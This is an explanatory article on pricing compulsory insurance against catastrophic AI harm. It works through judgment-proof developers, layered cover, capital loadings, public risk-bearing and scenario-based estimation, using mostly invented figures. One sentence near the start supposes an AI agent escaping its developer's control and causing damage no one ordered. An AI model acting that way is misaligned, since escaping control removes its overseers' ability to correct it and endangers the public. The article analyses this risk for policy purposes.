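# Subsidised or actuarially fair premiums for insurance against catastrophic AI harm

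## Why the price of compulsory AI catastrophe insurance is disputed

Compulsory AI catastrophe insurance is a proposed rule that would require companies building advanced artificial intelligence to hold cover, or pay into a common fund, against very large harms their systems might do to other people. A premium is *actuarially fair* if it equals the insurer's expected payout. If the premium is lower, taxpayers, other firms or uncompensated victims bear the rest of the cost. People disagree about who should bear that cost, and the disagreement is harder to settle because nobody has yet seen a loss of the kind the insurance would cover.

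A catastrophic AI harm here means an event, or a chain of connected events, in which an AI system contributes to mass casualties or many billions of dollars of damage. For example, a terrorist might use a model to design a pathogen, or a faulty or hijacked system might bring down an electricity grid. An AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself) might also escape its developer's control and do damage that nobody told it to do.

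Insurers often use "catastrophe" for much smaller events than writers on AI policy do. Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube, deals with losses that cut across ordinary business policies, such as cyber cover and cover for professional mistakes. Writers on AI policy have in mind events up to and including human extinction, which Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, places among the risks that no private insurer could take on. An estimate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in the AI insurance business, falls between the two, putting the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). AIUC has a product to sell, and some in the industry call its warnings overblown, but money could at least partly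 repair a loss of that size. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that insurance becomes largely irrelevant if AI does harm on the scale of a civilisation.

### The developer that cannot pay

Liability insurance pays damages that the policyholder owes to somebody else. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, give the example of a robot waiter that collapses while carrying plates. If the plates burn a customer, the restaurant owner may owe her compensation, which is the kind of loss liability insurance covers. It does not cover the restaurant's own broken dishes. Whether the owner wants a policy depends on how the possible debt compares with his wealth. He can afford to replace a few plates himself, but he would buy cover against a claim that could ruin him.

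That reasoning fails when the possible claim is much larger than the firm's assets. Lawyers and economists call a firm *judgment-proof* when it could not pay the damages a court might award against it. Suppose a developer could raise $10 billion before going bankrupt, and its model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year (an invented figure) of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million, because it cannot lose more than $10 billion. A safety measure that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. But it would save the developer only $5 million a year, so a developer that considers only its own finances will not buy it.

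Insurance can change that calculation if the developer must buy cover for the full $100 billion at a fair premium that follows its risk. The safety measure then cuts the premium from $100 million to $50 million, so the developer saves $50 million by spending $30 million. If it pays only a fifth of the fair premium, the measure saves it only $10 million and is again not worth buying. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which takes nuclear power as its model, bases much of its case for a mandate on this mechanism, because insurance turns a very uncertain cost after a disaster into a certain cost before it. Compulsion also prevents adverse selection, in which mainly the riskiest firms buy cover and drive up its price.

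It is debatable how judgment-proof the largest developers are. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives an expected valuation above $1 trillion for Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. That is ten times the cost of AIUC's catastrophe, but a valuation is not cash available for damages, and it would probably collapse in the same week as the catastrophe. Smaller developers don't have valuations that large. After an existential disaster, hardly anyone would be left to sue or to pay. Trout calls this an extreme judgment-proof problem and proposes that government charge developers risk-based fees in advance.

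Insurance can also create *moral hazard*, which is the weakening of an insured party's reasons to take care because someone else pays for the loss. If the developer in the example were fully insured at a flat premium, one that stayed the same whatever it did, the safety measure would save it nothing, compared with $5 million if it were uninsured. Insurers try to limit moral hazard by inspecting their customers and setting premiums according to what they find. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* concedes that these tools reduce the problem without removing it, because monitoring is expensive and disasters are too rare to supply the usual claims statistics. In other industries, some insurers have made firms safer and others have not.

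### Four premiums for one policy

A real mandate would probably require less than $100 billion of cover. If it required $20 billion, and the chance of a $100 billion disaster were still 1 in 1,000, at least four different sums could be called "the premium". The market and subsidised figures below are invented; the other two follow from the example.

| Premium | How it is built up | Price per year in the example |
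|---|---|---|
| Actuarially fair | The expected payout under the policy, and nothing more | $20 million |
| Market | The fair premium plus *loadings*, which pay for the insurer's capital, uncertainty, expenses and profit | $50 million |
| Subsidised | Anything below the fair premium, with someone else bearing the gap | $8 million, leaving $12 million to others |
| Full-cost | The fair premium plus a charge for expected harm that the policy does not pay for | $100 million |

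Much confusion comes from judging whether a government's price is subsidised by comparing it with private insurers' prices instead of with the expected payout. A government that offered this cover for $30 million would undercut every private insurer, but its price would not be subsidised because it would still exceed the expected payout. Critics could reply that taxpayers were being paid very little to bear the risk of a terrible year, but that objection is about the loading, the amount charged above the expected payout.

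The fair premium, for its part, does not make the developer pay for all the harm. Under a $20 billion policy the $30 million safety measure lowers the fair premium by $10 million, and it lowers the expected loss of the developer's own $10 billion by another $5 million. That is $15 million saved for $30 million spent. A premium that follows the risk would have to exceed $50 million a year, two and a half times the fair one, before the measure paid for itself. The full-cost premium is well above that mark. (Where its own assets would pay part of the excess, the full-cost charge should fall by that part, here to $90 million, or the developer pays for the same harm twice.)

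### Nothing to insure without liability

A liability insurer pays only when its customer owes damages, so if the customer would owe nothing, the fair premium is zero. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, the Institute for Law & AI's comments on that draft, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue against the idea that insurance alone could make AI companies bear their costs. A company that does not expect courts to hold it liable has no reason to buy liability cover. They argue that a mandate would not help either, because the price would stop tracking the risk. In the example, if gaps in the law or trouble proving the cause meant that victims recovered damages after only one disaster in ten, the fair premium for the $20 billion policy would drop from $20 million to $2 million, though the danger to the public would be unchanged.

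So a low premium can be actuarially fair and still give a regulator very little information about safety. This matters in the United States, where Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* describes liability for frontier AI development as unresolved in autumn 2026, with competing bills in Congress unlikely to move soon. Developers already limit what they owe their customers by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees a customer paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Catastrophe cover exists mainly for injured bystanders, who have signed no such contract.

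Weil and Arnold also reject a tax on AI risk as impractical because, in their view, nobody can measure the risk in advance, whereas a court can look at the harm after it has happened. The same objection applies to insurance pricing in general, because a risk-based premium needs the same advance measurement as a tax. If they are right, premiums under a mandate will rest on judgement, however carefully an actuary sets them out.

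The supply of insurance also affects liability law. Faure and Li note that legislators are often reluctant to create far-reaching liabilities that firms cannot insure. A thin insurance market can therefore hold back the liability that would give insurers something to price.

### What insurers were selling in late 2026

The market in late 2026 is thin. A few insurers sell policies written specifically for AI, but Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes most of them as narrow, often covering risks that existing policies may already have covered. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. CSIS puts the limit for specialist AI policies at $25–50 million per customer. The largest known cover for a developer is OpenAI's, at about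 $300 million for emerging AI risks. That figure comes from unnamed people in an October 2025 Financial Times story, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Even if the cover has doubled since, it would pay for well under one per cent of a $100 billion disaster.

A lack of money does not seem to be stopping developers from buying cover. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells such cover, so he has reason to stress the demand. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, found demand among ordinary businesses too. Over 90 per cent of the firms it surveyed saw a need for insurance against AI risks, and more than two thirds would pay at least 10 per cent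 extra for it. Those firms are users of AI, though, so their willingness to pay somewhat more for a business policy is weak evidence of what a developer would pay for catastrophe cover.

Many insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from the policies they already sell. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, made three optional exclusions available in January 2026. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from a firm's general liability policy (Rosanes, 2026, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*). A second removes only advertising injury, and a third applies to products and completed work. Some insurers have drafted their own exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI,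 so a plaintiff's allegation alone could void the cover. State regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests for AI exclusions by April 2026, according to reporting that CSIS cites. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that similar wording will spread to policies for directors and for professional errors.

These filings may overstate how widely insurers use AI exclusions. Rosanes describes 2,369 exclusion records across 49 states as already in force, but Bloomberg Law gives the same number as exclusions that insurers had filed, and it calls the rollout so far limited. "Filed" is the safer word, since AIG, for example, has secured the right to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to do so. Carrier Management (2026) cautions that the real extent of use may not become clear until policies come up for renewal. Marsh, the largest insurance broker,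 has told insurers that excluding AI would be a backward step and that it will steer clients elsewhere.

For now most AI exposure is "silent", meaning the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. Both AIUC and the broker Aon put the silent share above 90 per cent. If a catastrophe struck before the exclusions took effect, insurers could have to pay for a risk they had not charged for.

The main reason for the low limits is that many AI losses could happen at once. Insurers stay solvent because their customers' losses are mostly independent, but thousands of firms now run on the same few models, and a single defect could hurt them all. Aon's Kevin Kalinich says the fear is that one mistake by an AI provider "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". CSIS, citing a Geneva Association assessment, reports that generative AI fails outright on three of the industry's nine standard tests of insurability.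 Two of these concern the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's ignorance of what its customer is doing. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, naming loss frequency in one place and average loss size in another, but failing either test would make it hard for an underwriter to estimate expected losses.

RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, gives a broader picture of the record available to insurers, drawing on AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. Misinformation dominated the incidents, and the lawsuits clustered around intellectual property. The report also identifies five mechanisms by which AI could generate losses that accumulate across several lines of insurance. Actuaries cannot extrapolate the price of insuring against a pandemic from a record that consists mostly of false statements and copyright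 claims.

Anthropic acknowledged the shortage in documents it filed in October 2026 for its planned sale of shares to the public. It told investors that after a catastrophic AI incident, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to provide cover on the scale of the harm. The National Law Review quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to obtain cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Companies list a wide range of risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so the passage does not measure what insurers could pay, but it does agree with what brokers and insurers say. Some industry figures have responded by calling for a government backstop, a public promise to pay losses above what private cover pays.

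### A mandate without a market

No AI developer appears to be legally required to carry catastrophe insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, but the proposal had no official status when Faure and Li wrote in 2022. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends mandatory insurance for certain AI applications in the United States, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has urged governments to require it of AI companies, following the model used for nuclear power. These calls are good evidence that large jurisdictions have no such requirement, but weaker evidence about other countries, where only a search of each country's statutes would settle the question. Existing insurance requirements for particular products, such as cars, may also cover some AI systems.

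No law requires the leading developers to buy cover, so the shortage of it has not stopped them. They carry the risk themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic have considered setting aside investors' money for lawsuits. The market offers only a few hundred million dollars of cover, so a law that required $20 billion would in effect ban development unless the government or a pool of developers supplied the rest, at a price they would have to choose.

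Supporters of actuarially fair premiums argue that whoever takes a risk should pay for it. A developer that bears the expected cost of its accidents has a reason to prevent them and to withhold products whose benefits do not justify the danger. A subsidy weakens that reason and shifts the cost to people who never agreed to the risk.

Supporters of a subsidy point out that insurance protects no victims if nobody can obtain or afford it. They add that advanced AI may bring wide benefits, for example in medicine, to people who pay its developers nothing, so a premium based only on the harms could hold back a worthwhile technology. They think the public can reasonably pay part of the premium because it shares in the benefits.

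Much of the dispute depends on why private insurers would charge so much. If the $50 million market premium in the table consists of $20 million in expected losses and $30 million in loadings, a government that could bear the risk more cheaply could charge near $20 million, and developers would get affordable cover without a subsidy. But if expected losses alone are $50 million, as insurers fear, the same $20 million price would give each developer a subsidy of $30 million a year for the risk it imposes on other people.

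## Calculating the actuarially fair premium

An actuarially fair premium depends on how large the possible losses are, how likely each one is, and which part of a loss the policy pays. The last of these matters a great deal for catastrophe cover, because one insurer rarely takes the whole of a very large loss. Several payers usually divide it into *layers*, or bands of loss. An insurer might pay the first $1 billion, a group of developers the next $14 billion, and the government the part between $15 billion and $100 billion. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, suggest an arrangement of this kind for AI catastrophes, with private payers at the bottom and the government on top. (Trout works for the insurance start-up AIUC.)

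### From losses to a premium

Each layer has a lower limit and an upper limit. If the loss stays below the lower limit, the payer of that layer owes nothing. If the loss ends inside the layer, the payer owes the part above the lower limit. If the loss goes past the upper limit, the payer owes the full width of the layer and no more. With L for the loss, a for the lower limit and b for the upper one:

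Payment = min(max(L − a, 0), b − a)

To get the fair premium, multiply the payment in each possible event by the probability of that event, then add up the results.

In this invented example, one developer faces four possible disasters in a year, at most one of which can happen. They would cause harm of $1 billion (a 2% chance), $10 billion (0.5%), $100 billion (0.1%) or $1 trillion (0.01%). A real scheme would have to estimate such probabilities from scenarios, tests and near misses. The example also assumes that courts make the developer liable for every dollar of harm, though Weil and Arnold's argument about gaps in the law suggests that actual liability would be lower.

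| Harm and yearly chance | First $1bn | $1bn to $15bn | $15bn to $100bn | Above the cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn (2%) | $1bn | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10bn (0.5%) | $1bn | $9bn | 0 | 0 |
| $100bn (0.1%) | $1bn | $14bn | $85bn | 0 |
| $1tn (0.01%) | $1bn | $14bn | $85bn | $900bn |
| Expected amount per year | $26.1m | $60.4m | $93.5m | $90m |

For the layer from $1 billion to $15 billion, the smallest disaster costs the payer nothing. The $10 billion disaster costs it $9 billion, which adds $45 million to the fair premium when multiplied by the disaster's 0.5% probability. The two largest disasters each cost it $14 billion and, weighted by their probabilities, add $14 million and $1.4 million. The fair premium is therefore $60.4 million a year. The fair premiums for all three layers total $180 million a year, and the other $90 million of expected annual harm is above the upper limit of the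 cover.

Actuaries usually work with a smooth curve of possible losses instead of four events, for which a second method is easier. The fair price of each dollar of cover is the probability that the loss reaches that dollar. This probability is 0.61% between $1 billion and $10 billion, so that $9 billion of cover costs $54.9 million. It is 0.11% between $10 billion and $15 billion, so the remaining $5 billion costs $5.5 million. The total is again $60.4 million.

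The second method also shows why cover gets cheaper per dollar in higher layers. A dollar of cover costs 2.61 cents a year in the bottom layer and about 0.1 cents in the top layer. The top layer still has the largest premium because it is 85 times as wide as the bottom one. Its premium also depends most on the probabilities that people know least about. If the chance of the $100 billion disaster were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the fair premium for the bottom layer would rise by $1 million, while the top layer's would rise by $85 million.

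Yearly probabilities also depend on how much people use the model. Trout and colleagues calculate expected loss by multiplying severity, the probability of an incident per unit of use, and usage. If customers used the same model in the same way but twice as much, the yearly chance of an accident would roughly double, and so would the fair premium. They recommend that insurers measure usage directly, for example by counting requests to the model, because a company's size or revenue is a crude substitute. Their formula is meant for businesses that use AI agents. For a developer, it suits accidents in ordinary use better than theft of the model, because the theft needs to happen only once, however many customers there are.

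### Why a private insurer would charge far more

Whoever covers the top layer would collect $93.5 million a year and, on average, pay out $85 billion about once in 900 years. But the disaster could come in the first year, so victims need to know that the money is there from the start. The safest way to assure them is *full collateralisation*, which means setting aside the whole $85 billion in safe assets. Catastrophe bonds, which transfer disaster risk to investors, are fully collateralised, and Trout and colleagues attribute the bonds' high price to this.

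Investors who put up the $85 billion would earn interest on the safe assets, but they would want an extra return for tying up their money and possibly losing it. If that extra return, the net capital cost, is 6% (also an invented figure), the capital costs $5.1 billion a year. This is about 55 times the fair premium, and it brings the market premium to roughly $5.2 billion before inspection costs. Even at 1%, the capital would cost $850 million a year, nine times the fair premium.

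Insurers can sell ordinary policies much more cheaply because they don't need to hold the full amount for every customer. Suppose an insurer sold 1,000 policies of $85 million each, on unrelated risks, each with the same 0.11% chance of a claim. The expected payout would again be $93.5 million a year. But more than five claims would arrive in only about one year in a thousand, so $425 million of capital would almost always be enough. At 6%, that capital would cost about $26 million a year.

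An insurer covering the single AI layer must hold the entire $85 billion if it wants to survive all but one year in 1,000, because a claim is expected slightly more often than that. If it only wanted to survive all but one year in 200, it could hold no capital for this layer and fail when the disaster came. A private insurer's quote for a remote layer may therefore be low because the insurer doesn't hold enough capital to pay the claim.

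Adding more AI companies to an insurance pool would not necessarily reduce its cost. In *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools*, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) describe two ways a new member can do so: its losses may come at different times from the other members' losses, or it may be able to bear risk more cheaply. AI developers' losses could come at the same time if their models shared a weakness that one attacker could exploit. Their customers are also concentrated, and Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of model deployments. They judge that the risk of many AI claims arriving together is currently low or manageable with exclusions, but they expect this to change quickly. If a disaster caused share prices to fall, an insurer could also lose money on its investments in the same week as the claim.

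Uncertainty about the probability adds another loading. Suppose an underwriter has two equally believable models of the top layer, one with a yearly chance of 0.02% and the other with 0.2%. The average is 0.11%, so the fair premium is still $93.5 million. But if the more pessimistic model is right, the expected payout is $170 million, and a cautious underwriter will charge closer to that. Economists call this uncertainty *ambiguity*. Selling more policies doesn't remove it, because an underwriter who has chosen the wrong model is wrong about every customer.

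Competition makes the problem worse. Imagine that five insurers estimate the expected annual payout of the top layer at $20 million, $60 million, $90 million, $130 million and $170 million. Their average, $94 million, is almost exactly right. But if each insurer offers cover at its own estimate, the developer will buy from the insurer charging $20 million, which will then lose more than $70 million a year on average. The bidder who most underestimates a cost tends to win the contract, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. Insurers who know about it raise their estimates before they bid.

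*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* gives the winner's curse as the likely reason insurers charge extra for uncertainty. The paper predicts that insurers of AI catastrophes will pool their capacity, as nuclear insurers have done, which would remove the competition and so the need for this extra charge. A pool without competitors might overcharge, so the paper suggests regulated premiums or a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It also applies the winner's curse to AI developers. The most successful developers are probably among those that most underestimate the danger, so they would tend to find even a fair premium too high.

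The same paper argues that premiums would be prohibitive if the law did not cap the developer's liability. In the example, raising the cover from $100 billion to $1 trillion would add $90 million to the fair premium. If investors had to set aside the extra $900 billion at 6%, the capital would cost another $54 billion a year, so loading would make up nearly all of the prohibitive price.

### Whether the state can carry the risk more cheaply

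A government can borrow $85 billion after a disaster and repay it from taxes over many years, so it doesn't have to set the money aside in advance. A public insurer could therefore offer the top layer for $93.5 million without paying investors $5.1 billion. That price equals the expected payout, but it may not cover the whole cost to taxpayers, who have taken on a small chance of a very large bill.

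Economists argued about this in the 1960s. Spackman (2025) traces one side to Jack Hirshleifer, who promoted the view that taxpayers should expect as high a return from the state as investors expect from their own money. Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind replied in 1970 that when the public bears the risk of a public investment, "the total cost of risk bearing is insignificant". In a passage quoted by Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, they explain that this result comes from spreading each risk over a large number of people, not from the government's holding many different investments whose results even out. It could therefore hold even if the government insured only one AI developer.

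Suppose the country has 150 million taxpayers who each spend $60,000 a year. An $85 billion payout would cost each of them about $567, and the average cost per taxpayer is 62 cents a year. Someone who dislikes risk would pay more than 62 cents to be rid of it. For small risks, this extra amount grows with the square of the possible loss, so dividing the bill among twice as many people cuts each person's extra amount to a quarter and the total for the whole country by half. With a fairly strong dislike of risk (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 5), each taxpayer would pay only about 1.5 cents extra. The total for the whole country would be about $2 million a year, compared with the $5.1 billion that private capital would cost.

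According to *A note on the arrow-lind theorem*, the theorem requires that the government take all the project's gains and losses and pass them on through taxes, that each person's share shrink towards zero as the population grows, and that the gains and losses be independent of the income people would have had without the project. Baumstark and Gollier likewise limit the theorem to risks that are unrelated to fluctuations in the whole economy.

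Losses from an AI catastrophe would probably not be independent of the wider economy. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. They cite the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost an estimated $150 billion in today's money, of which loss of life and property accounts for only $56 billion. AI may be more closely tied to the economy than air travel and office towers were. The leading AI-related companies have produced about three quarters of the returns on the main American share index since ChatGPT appeared, so a disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could shrink pensions and tax revenue just when the government had to find $85 billion. The size of such a slump is a guess, but it is fairly clear that a catastrophe would weaken the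 economy.

Deborah Lucas, a finance economist at MIT, thinks that governments routinely ignore this cost. In *Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Can't Teach Us*, she compares taxpayers to "conscripted equity holders". A government can borrow cheaply because its lenders expect repayment whatever happens. Taxpayers absorb the losses through higher taxes or poorer services, much as shareholders absorb a company's losses. The low interest rate on government debt therefore does not measure what it costs taxpayers to insure an AI developer. Lucas also calls Arrow and Lind's proposition "radical" in a separate rebuttal.

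The example gives a rough idea of how much the bad timing could matter. With the same dislike of risk as before, a dollar is worth about 1.3 times as much to people whose spending has fallen by 5%, and 1.7 times as much after a fall of 10%. If the top layer paid out in such years, its cost to taxpayers would be equivalent to about $121 million or $158 million a year, instead of $93.5 million. If the $1 trillion disaster cut everyone's spending in half, a dollar would be worth 32 times as much, and that disaster's share of the cost would rise from $8.5 million to $272 million. Taxpayers' cost would reach the private insurer's $5.2 billion only if spending fell by more than half in both of the disasters that reach the layer.

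These figures assume that everyone suffers equally, and they are sensitive to that assumption. Lucas uses a model of the same type, in which the extra return for risk is 0.3% if spending varies by 2.5% a year, as it does for a whole country, but 5% if it varies by 10%, as is typical of individuals. She therefore prefers market prices, because analysts can check them and don't have to agree about how much people dislike risk.

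Spackman objects that taxation has no legal equivalent in a market, and that its costs are almost entirely different in kind from the costs of raising money from shareholders. That is a good objection to charging the developer 6% on $85 billion of capital that the government never sets aside, but it doesn't show that bearing the risk costs taxpayers nothing. On the evidence here, a government that charged exactly the fair premium would probably undercompensate taxpayers somewhat for the risk, but by much less than a comparison with private prices suggests.

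### How public budgets treat the risk

Governments already face this problem when they guarantee loans, because a guarantee, like an insurance policy, costs money only when something goes wrong. In the United States, the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires the budget to record the expected lifetime cost of a guarantee when the government makes it. Officials convert future payments into today's money using the interest rate on government debt. Apart from that conversion, the method resembles the calculation of an actuarially fair premium.

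*Fair-value* accounting adds a charge for market risk, the part of a risk that depends on the state of the whole economy. Despite the similar name, an actuarially fair premium leaves this charge out. Accountants add it either by using the interest rates that private investors would demand or by increasing the expected losses before converting them into today's money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, explains the reason for the charge in *Measuring the Cost of Government Activities That Involve Financial Risk*. People feel losses in a weak economy more than they enjoy equal gains in a strong one, because their incomes are already low when the losses come.

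The choice of method can turn an estimated profit into an estimated loss. CBO's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027*, published in July 2026, covers $1.9 trillion of planned loans and guarantees. Using the same projected payments, it estimates that they would save the government $15.3 billion over their lifetime under the standard rules but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. The fair-value cost was higher for every programme CBO analysed. The gap was widest, at 20.8% of the amount lent, for guarantees to companies that make long-term investments in small businesses, and CBO attributes this to their high market risk.

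CBO considers fair value the more complete measure, but official estimates do not generally use it. According to Brookings (2016), the House of Representatives passed bills in 2012 and 2014 to require CBO to use it in those estimates. Congress did require a market-based rate for the bank rescue during the financial crisis, which Brookings describes as an unusual step. CBO (2021) acknowledges that some analysts object to fair value on conceptual and practical grounds. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that a switch to fair value could make loans more expensive, which would give borrowers a reason to object too.

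Under fair-value accounting, a government's estimated cost for the top AI layer could be anywhere between a little over $100 million and several billion dollars, not necessarily $5.2 billion. Lucas explains that fair value means the price in a well-functioning market. It excludes anything extra that investors demand during a financial panic, and analysts can use models to estimate it where no market exists. But she advises against removing other parts of the market price, such as the payment investors want for holding something they can't easily sell, because nobody can reliably separate them from the charge for risk.

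Lucas also measures the cost of a public guarantee as the cash grant that would let its beneficiary buy the same protection privately. With a market premium of $5.2 billion and a government price of $93.5 million, the grant would be $5.1 billion a year. This measure fits poorly here because the developer could not find $85 billion of private cover at any price. The figure is useful mainly as a warning that a budget office could report a very large "subsidy" on a policy whose premium equals its expected payout.

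Cash accounting has a different weakness, because it can show a surplus for years even when the premium is too low. Cash accounts for the top AI layer would show a surplus of $93.5 million in all but about one year in 900, and would still show a surplus in those years if the government charged only $5 million. The American nuclear liability scheme has brought the government modest net revenue, according to Trout and colleagues, but an underpriced scheme would also do so until its first disaster. CBO's estimates for the federal terrorism insurance programme, in which the government shares losses with private insurers, are on a cash basis. *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget* (Beider and Torregrosa, 2020) discusses how they would differ if the budget recorded the cost when the government took on the risk.

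A government can pay to reduce this risk by buying private reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. CBO studied public and private risk sharing in terrorism, crop and flood insurance, and the flood programme buys such reinsurance. If the government bought reinsurance for part of the AI layer at a market price, it would spend more in an average year because the price would include loadings. In return, taxpayers would face a smaller bill after a disaster, and the budget would show some of the cost of risk that the fair premium leaves out.

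### Checking a claim that a premium is fair

- Find out which layer the premium pays for. A premium of $93.5 million is fair for the layer from $15 billion to $100 billion in the example, but it would be more than three times the fair price of the first $1 billion.
- Divide the premium by the width of the layer. The answer should lie between the chance that a loss will fill the layer completely and the chance that it will reach the layer at all. For the middle layer, those chances are 0.11% and 0.61%, so a premium below $15.4 million could not be fair.
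- Check whether the limit applies to each event or to the whole year. A second disaster in the same year would cost the insurer nothing more once a yearly limit had run out.
- Ask whether the figure comes from the average loss or the most likely one. The most likely loss in any year of the example is zero.
- Ask how much of the harm victims could actually recover in court.
- If someone calls a public premium subsidised, ask for the expected payout. If someone calls it unsubsidised, ask whether taxpayers receive anything for carrying the risk in a bad year.
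- In a government document, see whether "fair" means actuarially fair or fair value.
- Don't accept a run of profitable years as evidence. For the top layer, even a century without a claim would be unsurprising if the true chance were five times the one in the example.

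## Estimating losses from scenarios, tests and near misses

An insurer pricing a real version of the four-disaster example would have no past claims from which to work out the probabilities.

### What four quiet years show

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so the record of widely used generative AI is about four years long. Suppose that catastrophes arrive at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in four years is then e^(−4λ). A common way to find the highest rate that fits an empty record is to ask which rate would give such a quiet spell only a 5% chance:

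e^(−4λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ 4 ≈ 0.75 a year

The record is therefore compatible with three catastrophes every four years. If each one filled the layer from $15 billion to $100 billion, the fair premium for that layer would be about $64 billion a year, instead of the $93.5 million in the example. The record is also compatible with a premium near zero. It would take about 2,700 years without a catastrophe to lower the upper bound to 0.11%, the chance used in the example.

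Counting developers separately doesn't help much. Five developers with four quiet years each have 20 developer-years, which lowers the bound to 0.15 a year for each developer. That is still more than 100 times the example's figure. The developers' records are also not independent if their models share weaknesses.

Another approach, Bayesian statistics, starts with a prior belief about the rate and updates it with the evidence. When the evidence is only four years without an event, the estimate depends mostly on the prior. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.25 events a year after updating, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.125. Both priors are meant to be neutral, but the fair premiums they imply for the top layer differ by more than $10 billion a year.

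All of this assumes a constant rate, which is hard to believe of a technology that changes so quickly. If the danger had doubled every year, the four years together would equal only 1.9 years of exposure at the latest year's level. The upper bound would then be 1.6 catastrophes for the latest year and 3.2 for the coming year.

Smaller incidents are more common, but insurers may never hear of them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, compare AI insurance with cyber insurance, where companies did not disclose most attacks because no law required them to. A victim of an AI-assisted attack may not know the attacker used AI. Past claims can also mislead insurers when attackers change their methods. Ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, and insurers who had not expected this doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

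*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which deals with software subscriptions, argues that the only way to estimate how AI losses cluster is to borrow data from similar events, such as cloud outages and faulty software updates. This is reasonable for a defect that stops thousands of businesses working on the same day, but cloud outages are a poor guide to the losses from an engineered pathogen.

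### Breaking a disaster into steps

Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they needed the probability of a reactor accident that had never happened. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke such accidents into smaller failures, many of which had happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two main tools. A *fault tree* starts from the disaster and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An *event tree* starts from one failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Analysts assign a probability to every branch and multiply the probabilities along each path.

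Nuclear insurers added inspection to this kind of analysis. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s these insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy despite very little data, and partly credit site visits and specialist engineers. This is encouraging for minor and moderate incidents, which happen often enough for someone to check the ratings, but there have been too few large nuclear accidents to check a price for the worst ones.

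Jackson and colleagues also explain that the method suits AI less well because it assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail. They can do that for a pump, but a general-purpose model is used in settings its developer never saw, and it can fail while its output still looks correct.

Each year the American government asks terrorism insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of these exercises, in which a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The instructions give the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighbourhoods under the plume. An insurer can identify its policies in that area and add up its losses from property damage, lost business and worker injuries. The exercise estimates how large the losses would be, but not how likely the attack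 is.

Carpenter and colleagues propose extending the exercise to AI. One group would write detailed disaster stories, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate each story's probability and cost. The writers would then use the estimates to produce new stories. The proposal addresses the most obvious weakness of scenario pricing, that a disaster nobody has thought of adds nothing to the premium. Repeating the process should reduce the number of unimagined disasters, though Carpenter and colleagues accept that some will always remain. An insurer can roughly estimate how much is missing by checking, after each new incident, whether any scenario on its list had described it.

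American regulators use scenarios to decide how much insurance a space launch needs. Before a launch, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the *maximum probable loss*, the largest loss it can reasonably expect. For harm to the uninvolved public, its rules count a loss as reasonably expected if the chance is at least 1 in 10 million. Analysts work out how the rocket could fail along its route, where the debris would land and what it would hit, to find the largest loss that meets that threshold. The operator must insure up to that amount or $500 million, whichever is lower, and the government has conditionally promised to pay some claims above the insurance.

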